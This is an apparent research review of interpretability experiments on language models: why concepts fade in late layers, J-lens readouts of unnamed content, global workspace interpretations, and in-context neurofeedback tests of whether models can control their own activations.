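Activations do tend to get longer as they pass through a network. If a layer adds an update u to an activation h, the new squared length is

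|h + u|² = |h|² + 2(h · u) + |u|²

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that each layer adds an update to the activation, so the activation gets longer unless the update points far enough against it. In GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with 48 layers, activations lengthen by about 4.5 percent per layer on average. They roughly double over the last 16 layers, which would halve the cosine similarity between the activation and a concept that those layers neither strengthened nor weakened.

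Growth isn't always so even. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers past the middle add much less relative to the existing activation than earlier layers do, except for the last few. The drowning-out explanation depends on a late increase like this, since the concept has to persist through the middle layers and fade at the end.

A concept that fades in this way also loses influence. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so the direction of an activation matters far more than its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes for networks of this type. The final output step also rescales its input, so in the example the concept would have less than half its former effect on the scores for the next token. Drowning out could therefore prevent the model from writing "aquariums" even if no part of the network suppresses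 the word.

Drowning out can explain only some kinds of fading, because it divides the cosine by some factor and can never bring it to zero. Going from 0.30 to 0.01 would take a thirtyfold increase in length, which is a large increase for the last third of a network. But if a concept starts only a little above baseline, a much smaller increase would make it indistinguishable from noise.

### The last layers turn to the next word anyway

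The J-lens shows the switch in more detail. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. Words for the activity, such as "imagine" and "focused", also appeared. In the final layers, the top token was "edly", the rest of "crookedly".

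The same thing happened when the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence. The readout moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and then to the next token of the sentence. In another example, the prompt was to count to five and introspect deeply. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" stayed near the top until the final few layers, where the next token replaced them. Nothing in that prompt stopped the model from writing about its thoughts, so it had no obvious reason to hold those words back.

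The same shift happens on ordinary text, and Gurnee and colleagues call the layers past the 92 percent mark "motor" layers, because these drive the next token. (Lindsey's "motor impulse" is narrower, and means a concept that is still above baseline in the last layer.)

Part of this result follows from how the lens works. At the last layer it shows the model's output scores, so the predicted next token has to rank first. A ranked list also can't show whether the network removed "orange" or only raised other tokens above it.

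There is a structural reason to expect a switch, though. When a later position attends to an earlier one, it reads what that position held on entry to the same layer. Later positions therefore never read the last layer's output, which the network uses only to choose the next token. A concept can be useful in the middle layers, but in that final output it can only help or harm the prediction. Training therefore favours representing the next word there, whatever the model represented earlier. For example, a model that needs "spider" to work out a number of legs also ends up with a number in the last layer, and we wouldn't describe that as holding back the word "spider".

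### Routine clearing

A network might also remove a concept for reasons other than restraint. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) sorted some of the neurons in older models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of such a set. Prediction neurons were most common about 85 percent of the way through the layers, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers, where the MLP updates were also largest.

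Lad and colleagues hypothesize that these late neurons may delete features that are no longer needed and would only add noise to the prediction, but they mention that the neurons could instead be adjusting the model's confidence. If the neurons do delete such features, the aquarium concept might disappear along with everything else that doesn't help to predict "wall".

Similar removal happens to the token that a model has just read. One view was that later updates gradually obscure the token's identity. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models also remove it more directly. Over 80 percent of the neurons that detect particular tokens write an update that points away from the tokens that activate them. This is only indirect evidence, because a word from the prompt is not the same as a concept the model carries along while copying text. But it shows that explicit removal can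 be part of ordinary prediction, without any instruction to suppress a concept.

### Open-weight models copy well with or without fading

The replication on 14 open-weight models found clear fading in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, the two largest Qwen models it covered. Some of the smaller Qwen models and the Gemma models had a similar but much smaller drop at the end. None of the Tulu checkpoints showed a silent representation. If the late burst in Llama 3.1 70B is typical of its family, which includes Tulu 3, then large final updates don't automatically make a concept fade.

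Fading also varies by word within a single model. In Qwen3-14B, "mirrors" returned to baseline by the final layer, but "denim" stayed above it. A general skill at keeping thoughts out of the text should work for both words, so the difference is some evidence against the restraint explanation, though a skill can be uneven. It is also some evidence against the simplest version of the drowning-out explanation, because the model copies the same sentences in both cases.

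The concept vectors may explain some of the variation. Lindsey's method records an activation just before the model answers "Tell me about mirrors". A last-layer activation will mostly reflect the first token of that answer, which might be the word itself, "The" or a formatting symbol, depending on the word. If the first token is generic, the vector would contain little that is specific to the concept, and the concept would seem to fade even if it hadn't. The same problem could affect comparisons between models if newer ones tend to open their answers differently. Experimenters could check which tokens the last-layer vectors make more likely.

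If a concept in the last layer were an impulse to speak, models without fading should copy less accurately. The replication tested this by multiplying together the probabilities of each correct token, given the sentence so far. The Qwen and Gemma models had a high probability of copying the whole sentence under both "think" and "don't think". The Tulu models did worse, mostly because they tended to open with a quotation mark, which is unrelated to the concept.

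A concept can be present in the last layer without reaching the text. Suppose the correct next word has a score of 20 and "aquariums" has a score of 2. Softmax turns the difference of 18 into a ratio of e^(−18), so "aquariums" is about 0.000000015 times as likely as the correct word. If thinking about aquariums raised its score to 8, the ratio would be e^(−12), or about 0.000006. The word would be about 400 times as likely as before but would still almost never appear. "Motor impulse" is therefore a rather strong term for a cosine above baseline, which can occur even when the model is very unlikely to write the word.

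These copying results exclude the last token of each sentence, where every model did poorly under "think". Many of them favoured a comma or something similar, as though the sentence would continue. So the instruction seems to affect the output at the one point where the model could easily add something of its own. But a comma is weak evidence that the continuation would have mentioned the concept.

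### Does confidence come first?

If Lindsey's explanation is right and confidence about the next word drowns out the concept, the concept should decline once that confidence has formed. The replication used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct next token at each layer, along with the entropy of the prediction (how widely probability is spread over the vocabulary). For each concept, it then located the layer where confidence formed and the layer where the concept declined.

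The decline layer is the average of the layers where the concept's strength drops after its peak, weighted by the size of each drop. For example, if the strength drops by 0.04 at layer 30 and by 0.02 at layer 36, the decline layer is (0.04 × 30 + 0.02 × 36) / 0.06 = 32. The confidence layer is the same kind of average, weighted by rises in probability or falls in entropy. The analysis included only words that lost more than 10 percent of their peak strength by the final layer, which left 17 to 39 of the 50 words in each model.

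Confidence typically formed before the concept declined, as the drowning-out explanation predicts. But when confidence formed later for a word, the decline didn't reliably come later too. The correlation between the two timings wasn't significant in any model when confidence was measured by entropy. With probability as the measure, it was weakly positive, and significant in only two models, Qwen3-235B and an early checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B.

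This is weaker evidence against drowning out than it may seem. The confidence layer hardly varied from word to word. Its range by the probability measure was 0.5 to 3.8 layers, depending on the model, while the decline layer's range was 4.5 to 16.4 layers. So little variation makes a correlation hard to detect even if the two layers are connected. The test also compares words within a model, whereas Lindsey was explaining a difference between models. And drowning out depends on the size of the next-word component, which confidence measures only roughly.

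The order of events is no better evidence for drowning out, because routine clearing and restraint could both easily begin once the network's next-word prediction has settled.

### Measuring removal directly

Fading can show that the model is not saying the concept, or at least that the concept has little influence on the next word, but it can't show that something suppressed the concept. To test for suppression, experimenters need the unnormalised projection, which stays at 3 in the earlier example while the cosine falls. Kowalski and colleagues did measure projections, but their scores come from each model's best layer, so they don't measure what happens in the last layers.

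The projection also makes it possible to trace a loss to particular layers. Take the concept's direction v at layer m, where the concept is strongest, scale it to length 1, and keep it fixed. Because each layer adds its updates to the residual stream, the change in the projection by the last layer L is a simple sum:

p_L − p_m = Σ (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ) · v, summed over layers m + 1 to L

If the concept has only been drowned out by other signals, the layers' updates to its projection will sum to nearly zero. If the projection falls from 3 to 0.5, the updates sum to −2.5, and the largest negative terms come from the layers responsible.

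A negative sum could still be a side effect of other computation. An update of length 20 that serves only to predict "wall" might have a cosine of −0.05 with the aquarium direction, which would reduce the projection onto that direction by 20 × 0.05 = 1, a third of its value. A fair test would therefore measure how the same updates change concepts that the prompt never mentioned. Later layers may also re-encode a concept in a new direction, in which case the falling projection onto the old one would exaggerate the loss.

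The next step would be to disable the suspected component. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a suitable method, which it used on three small models with sentences in which a repeated name would be the wrong completion. It replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's average over many prompts and positions, then measured how much the model's preference for the correct name weakened. In each model, the head with the largest effect attended to the repeated name and lowered its score. In the copying task, experimenters could do the same with heads and MLPs in the last layers, averaging over many concepts, and look for a component whose replacement raises the aquarium projection again.

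Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this in *iLens*. They took a single activation, passed it through the remaining layers while blocking attention to every other position, and looked at which words came out. They gradually reduced the layers' updates from full strength to 1 percent over the last fifth of the layers. Averaged over 18 models, this made the intermediate concept easier to recover on misspelled words and two-step questions, while full-strength updates predicted the next token better. They conclude that next-token prediction can otherwise "shadow" such concepts.

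Their results were different for a version of the copying task in which the model does a calculation such as 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. There, the concepts were easier to recover with the late MLP updates at full strength. Those MLPs may have been helping with the calculation, since the only other text task with this pattern was also arithmetic. They could still obscure a word like "aquariums", which needs no calculation. In any case, turning down a whole layer weakens both the updates that would obscure a concept and the updates that would remove it, so the method can't distinguish between them.

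Even a component that clearly removed the concept might be doing routine clearing. If the model is holding back, the concept should fade more where the word is more likely to slip out. After "ook" the next token is almost certain to be "edly", so there is nothing to hold back, but at the end of a sentence the model could easily go on to mention aquariums. Drowning out predicts nearly the opposite, with the most fading where the next token is most certain. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

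| Explanation | Projection in the last layers | Effect of replacing the responsible component | Where the concept should fade most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning out | Stays about the same | The cosine recovers but the projection doesn't change | Where the next token is most certain |
| Routine clearing | Falls | The projection recovers | Wherever the concept doesn't help to predict the next token |
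| Restraint | Falls | The projection recovers | Where the word could most easily slip into the text |

Almost every token in a copying task is predictable, so the last column can't vary much. The comparison would work better if the model wrote its own sentences about paintings after being told to think about aquariums and never mention them.

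## Can a model bring up content that the prompt never names?

How a concept fades is weak evidence of how it arose. In most of the experiments so far, the prompt contained the word for the concept that grew stronger, so later positions could have copied it from the prompt. If the concept still appears when the prompt omits the word, copying the word can't explain it. Gurnee and colleagues report several such cases in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, along with experiments on what makes the unnamed content appear.

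### Orange, seven and forty

When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens readout at "ook" in "crookedly" showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When the prompt told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the readout showed "nine" and then "seven", in the order of the calculation. Neither prompt contained any of these words.

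In the third demonstration, the model reads a passage and has to silently count the characters in each line. The second line has 40 characters. At the line break after it, the readout goes from "lines", "sentence" and "length" to "forty". The readout also contains 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty", so the model may have a good estimate of the length but not an exact count.

Over many trials of these three kinds, larger Claude models tended to show the target more often. Tests with concept vectors found no such trend, and Lindsey found a larger think/don't-think gap in the less capable Claude models. Larger models may be better at holding something in mind when told to. They may also work out more from whatever they read, which would make the target show up more often without deliberate control.

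### What a model works out without being asked

Reading a word is often enough to bring up related words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma. After the single word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When all the words on a list belonged to one category, nearly all 80 reached the top 25 at some layer within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. So "orange" is roughly what we should expect from any prompt that mentions citrus fruits.

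Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect that a model can bring up content the prompt never names. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts at the token "Jordan", before later text determines which of them are useful. Later positions then use the relevant ones. His argument appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of assessments that Anthropic published with the paper.

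The unrequested content can also be a judgment. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While Claude is still processing that sentence, the readout contains "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose is an ordinary 1,000 mg, the readout at the same point contains "safe" and "safely".

For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, so orderly steps like those from "nine" to "seven" don't require an instruction to concentrate. In the bare-mention comparison, merely including a sum in the prompt brought up its answer on most trials. The appearance of unnamed content rules out copying a word from the prompt, but not automatic elaboration, in which the network works out the associations and implications of whatever it reads.

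Copying may play a part in the arithmetic example too. The network could compute "seven" once, at the position of the sum in the prompt, and later positions could fetch the result by attention. This could still produce "nine" before "seven" at "ook", because attention at each layer draws on the states of earlier positions on entry to that layer. If the readout at the sum moves from "nine" to "seven", the readout at a position that attends to it could well do the same. An experimenter could test this by replacing "seven" with another number in the network's internal state at the sum's position only. If the readout at "ook" changed to match, the network would be fetching a finished answer.

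### Keeping a running count

Counting characters is a better test because the right number depends on text that the instruction doesn't contain, and it changes with every token. A model that only brought up a few associations when it read "count the characters" would soon be wrong.

The models also do worst here, with Opus 4.5 scoring between 14 and 56 percent depending on the phrasing. Guessing at random among the 11 possible line lengths, from 35 to 45 characters, would be right 9 percent of the time. Opus 4.5 scores far above that with the best phrasing but only slightly above it with the worst. The measure also ignores positions where no number ranks first, so a model could score well even if it only occasionally produced a correct number.

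Line width is an imperfect test because language models keep track of it even without being told to. In text with lines of roughly equal length, a model needs a running count of the current line's length to predict where the next line break will come. The instruction may only lead the model to put into words a count it already keeps.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 11 passages. For each, the model had to continue the passage with line breaks in the right places, state the width of a line, or give the first letter of that width written as a word. They also repeated each task after replacing the J-lens direction for each number in the forties with the direction for the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

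| Task | Positions with number words near the top of the readout | Normal result | Result after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | A line break at about the right column | The same line break |
| State the width | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the width's first letter | More than 20 | F | S |

(An exact replacement would have changed 46 to 66.) The other passages showed much the same pattern. The model did all three tasks well, so it had the count available each time, but number words appeared only when the question required them. If the network automatically turned everything it computed into words, number words should have appeared during the continuation too.

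In the first-letter task, the model never writes the number, but number words were more common than when it had to state the width. So they can't just be an answer the model will write later. The network uses the count as an input to a further step.

This is more than automatic elaboration, but it doesn't come close to showing that the model manages its own thoughts, because any system that answers questions has to retrieve what they are about. The instruction to count silently comes closer to what the Control reading describes, since nobody asks for the number afterwards and the count serves no purpose in the text. However, scores on that version vary widely.

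A cleaner test would use a quantity that ordinary prediction doesn't need. For example, researchers could instruct the model to copy a sentence while counting how many times the letter "e" has appeared so far. The count should rise at the right tokens when the model is instructed to count, but not when the prompt only mentions that "e" is a common letter. To pass, the model would have to start a calculation that copying doesn't require and continue it through the whole sentence.

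### One passage, two questions

The same paper shows that a question can also determine whether a grammatical label appears. Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before the same passage, asking the model either to predict the next word or to name some property of the text. They then counted the positions in the passage where the property's name reached the top ten of the readout.

In one example, the passage breaks off where an adjective should follow. When asked for the next word, the model answers "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appears in the readout. When asked what part of speech the next word will be, the model answers "adjective", and related words appear in the readout at three positions in the passage. In another example, "past" appears when the model is asked when the events took place, but not when it only has to continue the story.

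Four more passages, on dialect, register, grammatical number and tone, gave similar results. The labels appeared at few or no positions under the next-word question and at several under the other question. The model's predictions fit the property under both. For instance, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" without "British" appearing as a label. The network can therefore use a property without producing its label, and the question affects whether the label appears.

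No label appears in its question, but some questions contain closely related words. "Part of speech" might bring up "adjective" by association, much as "shark" brings up "whale". If association were the only cause, "noun" and "verb" should appear about as readily as "adjective", so their ranks would make a useful control. The experiment also uses only one passage per property, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how reliable it is.

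As with the line widths, the network is preparing an answer here. The results fit a version of context-dependent retrieval in which the network retrieves content it has computed as well as words from the prompt. This version goes beyond the Priming reading, which explains the effect by attention to the concept's own word.

### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

If a model can change its representation of a text just by being told to imagine it differently, then telling it to imagine that some JavaScript code is Python should bring up much that the prompt doesn't name, since the two languages differ in keywords, punctuation and layout. The imagined-property experiment, discussed earlier in connection with bare mentions, tests for this.

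The instruction made words such as "python" much more prominent in the J-lens readout but barely changed the output of a probe for the property itself. The model brought up the label, which the prompt supplied, but little or nothing of what usually goes with it.

The reverse also happened when a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. So either measure can be high while the other is low, and the probe's weak response isn't because it never responds.

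Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that Claude has trouble modulating patterns outside the J-space. This conclusion rests on four properties of text (programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalisation), which are a narrow basis for such a general claim. They are also properties of the words on the page, and a person who imagines that a JavaScript function is Python still sees JavaScript. Imagining an absent object may be different. When Gemma 3 27B was told to imagine an absent object, its activations moved toward vectors made from pictures of that object, but nobody has checked how much of that movement lies outside the J-space.

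### Avoiding a word by representing it

The readouts show which content is present but not what the network does with it, so Gurnee and colleagues removed the content and observed the effects. They used sentences that only hint at their subject, such as one describing a holiday with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and an iron tower, which points to France. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. This design borrows from Jacoby's inclusion and exclusion instructions.

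The experiment used only the 63 items for which the model gave the implied answer at least 85 percent probability when asked to name it and at most 15 percent when asked to avoid it. The researchers then removed the J-lens direction for that answer from one of two ranges of layers, 38 to 54 percent or 75 to 92 percent of the way through the network.

Removing the concept from the later range made the model less likely to write "France" under both questions, which makes sense if those layers prepare the next word. Removing it from the earlier range hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to say something else. A change of the same size to another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation.

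Since the experimenters chose items with few failures, a fivefold rise in failures, for example from 3 to 15 percent, may still leave avoidance successful most of the time. But the result is causal evidence that the network uses a representation of something unnamed to keep a word out of its reply. It also gives some support to the idea that a model has to keep a concept available to avoid it, which might be why "don't think about X" so often fails.

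The result could also have a more mundane explanation, because the questions take different numbers of steps. Naming the country takes one step, from the Louvre and the iron tower to France. To name another country, the network must first identify France and then exclude it. Tasks with an unstated middle step generally depend heavily on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's ten strongest directions at each position over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

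To distinguish the two explanations, one could ask the model for the capital of the country the sentence describes. This task also takes two steps, but the model has nothing to suppress. If removing France from the earlier layers did as much harm in this task as in the avoidance task, the number of steps would be the better explanation.

Even on the more generous interpretation, the model is controlling its output. It was not told to suppress France in its activations, and it succeeds by continuing to represent France internally.

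### Thinking about two things at once

If concentrating on something uses a limited resource, a second task should interfere with it. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on either two topics, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or one topic and the calculation 3² − 2.

The two topics interfered very little with each other. At "ook", words for fruit and words for animals alternated in the readout, and at "on" there were neither. Across all trials, when one topic was in the top ten at some token, the other was there too 46 percent of the time. To estimate what this figure would be without interference, the researchers measured the second topic on a different prompt, where it was the only one, and got 53 percent.

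When the model had to think about a topic and work out a sum at the same time, the two usually appeared at different tokens. Citrus words appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on". The topic and the answer shared a token 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in the control. Combining the tasks interfered with the sum more than with the topic. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 95 percent of trials when the sum was the only task, and in 72 percent when the model also had a topic to think about.

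This counts slightly against the view that "seven" is merely a finished answer fetched from the prompt. Fetching "seven" should be no harder than fetching "orange", and it isn't obvious why the two would tend not to appear together. The top-ten rule may be part of the explanation, because words like "equals" and "answer" can push fruit off the list. But animals and fruit also compete for the same ten places, and they mostly appear together. It seems more likely that the network is still calculating at some of these tokens, leaving less room for anything else.

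Interference isn't necessarily a sign of effort. In memory research, dividing people's attention was informative because it reduced deliberate recollection without affecting automatic influences. An equivalent test here would need a prompt that mentions the sum without giving any instruction about it. If thinking about citrus fruits made the answer disappear just as often with this prompt, the two pieces of content would be interfering with each other whether or not the model was trying to produce them. If the answer disappeared only for the instructed sum, that would suggest that the instruction starts a process of its own.

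### What outside researchers made of the results

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory. According to this theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, give a largely favourable assessment in their essay *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

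They single out the results on adjectives and line widths, and describe the line-width result as "the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand". They also compare the avoidance result to the way the prefrontal cortex helps people and other primates suppress a dominant response. They had also suggested an inclusion and exclusion test and a test with two concepts, and Anthropic added these experiments while revising the paper.

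Another of their suggestions led to a preliminary result about retaining information. The model saw sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that started with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing the J-space impaired the model's completions when many other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. Content that must last over many tokens may therefore depend on the J-space more than content that is needed immediately, which is another reason to prefer running counts to single associations.

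Dehaene and Naccache also have reservations. A brain sustains a thought through activity that loops back on itself, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once, with no comparable loop within that pass. They acknowledge that successive layers and tokens may partly make up for this. They also consider it unsettled whether the J-space's capacity limits resemble human ones. Their standard for a workspace is that information should be available for flexible use, which a model could achieve without ever bringing anything to mind on purpose. Their second standard is that the system should monitor itself, and they see only preliminary signs of this.

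Nanda accepts that models have something like a working memory for intermediate results, and has no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. But he was surprised that instructions to think about something work at all, and especially that "think about X" has more effect than "don't think about X". He says he has no great hypothesis about the mechanism. He and two collaborators repeated the experiment on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, and he reports "moderate success". They could not reproduce the separate results on intermediate steps in arithmetic, possibly because they made a mistake or because Qwen is weaker than Claude. Whether a model shows intermediate results like the "nine" and "seven" in Sonnet 4.5 may depend on how good it is at mental arithmetic.

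The most direct criticism of the workspace interpretation comes from the philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

- Some representations are available for report, reasoning and control.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters it and what it affects.
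- The stream has the full structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive its contents.

They find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second, and they think the third may not even be true of the human brain. Part of their argument is that the J-lens selects directions by their influence on what the model will write, so it isn't surprising that those directions are influential. The directions could still have become influential for unrelated reasons, some because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for stories.

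The second claim matters for deliberate control, although Butlin and colleagues don't discuss it in those terms. If a single mechanism determined what enters the J-space, a goal such as "concentrate on this" could act through it for any content. Success with fruit, sums and line widths looks more like a collection of learned habits if each enters through a separate mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues found that the task affects what enters, and they suspect something like selective attention, but they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism.

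## Can a model shift an internal state when it must find out for itself what is rewarded?

The instruction "Concentrate on citrus fruits" can prime a network to represent "orange" by describing oranges without naming them. A stricter test omits the description too. Researchers compute a score from the model's activations and show the model only that score or a label based on it. The model must then work out which internal state they are rewarding. If nothing in the conversation reveals the target, neither a prompt word nor its associations can explain a shift toward it.

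The method comes from neurofeedback, in which a computer turns a person's brain activity into a score and the person tries to raise it, often without knowing what it measures. People usually practise for hours or days, long enough for connections in their brains to change. A language model has to work out how to raise its score within a single conversation, because its parameters stay fixed.

### Matching a label

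Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted the method for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The model sees up to 256 sentences, each followed by a label of 0 or 1. An opening message explains that the label scores "the activation of your brain" during the sentence. To compute a label, the researchers took the average activation h̄ over the sentence's tokens at one layer and projected it onto a chosen direction w:

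a = w · h̄

The label is 1 if a is above the median and 0 otherwise. Every label in a prompt comes from the same direction, so the examples define the target without naming it.

The sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. One target direction was a probe that Li and colleagues had trained to separate the two kinds of sentence. The others were principal components. The first is the direction along which activations vary most across sentences, and each later one captures the most remaining variation. The researchers used components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512, most of which have little to do with morality and no obvious meaning.

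They gave the models three tasks:

- Reporting. The model predicts the label of a new sentence.
- Explicit control. The model has to imitate label 1 (or label 0) in a sentence of its own.
- Implicit control. The model gets the same instruction, but the researchers prefill a sentence from the dataset, chosen without regard to the label.

They measured control with Cohen's d, the difference between the average projections under the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation:

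d = (ā₁ − ā₀) / s

In half of the prompts they swapped the labels, so a model that simply reacted to the digit "1" would gain nothing.

Explicit control worked best for the morality direction. The effect grew with the number of examples and was generally larger in deeper layers and bigger models. Llama 3.1 70B's activations sometimes went beyond the range that the dataset's sentences normally produce. Implicit control showed a similar pattern, but the effects were much smaller and close to zero in the early layers. So most of the effect depended on the model choosing its own words, though some of it remained when the researchers fixed the words.

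The models were not very precise, however. For components 128 and 512, the instruction moved the target direction less than it moved the average component. Even for the early components, prompts aimed at some other direction usually had a larger effect than prompts aimed at the component itself. A model that had located a particular direction should do better. The models seem more likely to have picked up a general theme from the examples, which shifted many directions at once.

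Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small subset of their activations. They also don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. This concession is significant because in-context learning could explain the results without the model having any access to its activations.

### What the examples give away

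Suppose the sentences labeled 1 are about helping strangers and those labeled 0 are about cheating in exams. Any reader can guess the theme. If a model then writes a sentence about kindness, its activations will be typical of such sentences, and the probe will score it as a success.

Prefilling the sentence blocks this route but leaves another. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* points out, the model may prepare to write something kind, and its activations on the prefilled tokens may reflect that planned reply. Lindsey concedes a similar possibility for the copying task, but there the prompt contains the exact sentence to write, so the model has no reason to prepare anything else. The problem is more serious here because the model is told to write a new sentence in the manner of label 1 and can't know that the researchers will replace it.

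Both objections arise because the text reveals the target. To rule them out, *In-Context Neurofeedback* requires privileged access, meaning that the model's internal states must encode the target but its input and output must not reveal it. The paper illustrates the need for this with an experiment by Siyuan Song and colleagues on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Models seemed able to report their own temperature, but after writing a "crazy" sentence they generally reported a high one, whatever the real setting. Another model could guess the temperature just as accurately from the same text.

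In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether the labels in the reporting task had the same weakness. They first shuffled the moral labels among the sentences before training the probe. The resulting probe still defines a direction and still derives labels from the model's activations, but those labels no longer follow the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell from well above chance to roughly what the models would get by always guessing the more common label, in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in a Qwen 2.5 model.

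In their second test, on the principal components, they trained simple classifiers on the activations at layer 0, which encode individual words before the network combines them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the language models did from the same number of examples. The labels therefore depended largely on which words were in the sentence, and a model could do well without using any deeper layer.

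Neither test shows how the models made their predictions. A model might use its deeper activations even when the words would be enough. The shuffled direction may also have been hard for another reason, since Li and colleagues had found that directions accounting for little of the variation are harder to report. But the tests remove the main reason to think the models needed privileged access.

Explaining the control results then requires only that models can write about a chosen theme, which, as Singh and colleagues say, they plainly can. This explains explicit control well, but it explains implicit control only if combined with the planned-reply objection, which nobody has tested directly. One test would be to tell the model in advance which sentence it will have to write. If the shift disappeared, it probably came from preparing a different sentence.

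To find a hidden target, a model also has to be sensitive to its own state, and another experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that this sensitivity is crude. They either added a concept vector to a model's activations, filled the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi", or did neither, and asked the model which they had done. In one version, when they had added a vector, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 40 percent of the time and chose the prompt 38 percent of the time. The model often detected something unusual but couldn't reliably tell whether the cause was in its activations or the prompt.

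### A score with nothing to go on

The main experiment in *In-Context Neurofeedback* removes the examples. The prompt describes a game in which the model must maximise a score based on "my own criteria" while writing only one given sentence. The model writes the sentence, receives a score, and writes the same sentence again, for 50 turns. Only the scores change in the visible text, so a reader can't tell from it what they measure.

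The scores come from a probe that reads the activations at one layer, averaged over the sentence. For one set of sentences, the probe estimates the probability p that the sentence is positive in sentiment. The researchers used three scoring rules:

- Direct: 100p, rounded down, so the model earns more by making its representation of the sentence more positive.
- Reversed: 100 minus the direct score, so the model earns more by making it more negative.
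- Random: any whole number from 0 to 100, whatever the activations are.

A model could succeed in principle. It can still attend to its activations on earlier copies of the sentence and to the scores that followed them. Later layers could compare the high-scoring copies with the low-scoring ones, and the model could shift its activations toward whatever distinguished the high-scoring ones. But it would have to do this without any record in the text of what was different.

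The researchers ran the game on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and on Qwen3 8B and 32B, with probes at five depths from the first layer to the last. The probes measured sentiment, whether an action is morally acceptable, and whether a statement is true. Each dataset supplied about 250 fixed sentences. The sentiment sentences were all neutral, which left room to move in either direction. After each turn, they also asked the model to classify the sentence, for example as positive or negative, in a side branch that didn't affect the game.

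At the middle layer, the sentiment probe's output rose over the 50 turns under the direct, reversed and random scoring rules. With the direct score alone, this rise would have looked like successful control. Repeating a sentence and receiving numbers evidently changes the activations by itself, so the useful comparison is between the direct and reversed scores at the final turn.

### Forty-five results out of 120

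There were 120 tests, one for each combination of three datasets, four models, five depths and two measures (the probe's output and the model's own classification). In 45 of them, the final value was significantly higher under the direct score than under the reversed one, after correction for the number of tests. The table breaks the results down by model and dataset, with ten tests for each combination.

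| Model | Sentiment | Morality | Truth | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 30 |
| All | 24 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 45 of 120 |

So many significant results would be very unlikely if these models had no control and the scores had no other effect. Something in the conversation pushes the activations in the rewarded direction more often than chance would. But the results cluster in one dataset and one model, and the larger Qwen model does much worse than the smaller one. The full paper of *In-Context Neurofeedback* says the models do not demonstrate reliable control, which describes these numbers better than an earlier abstract's claim that they do not demonstrate control.

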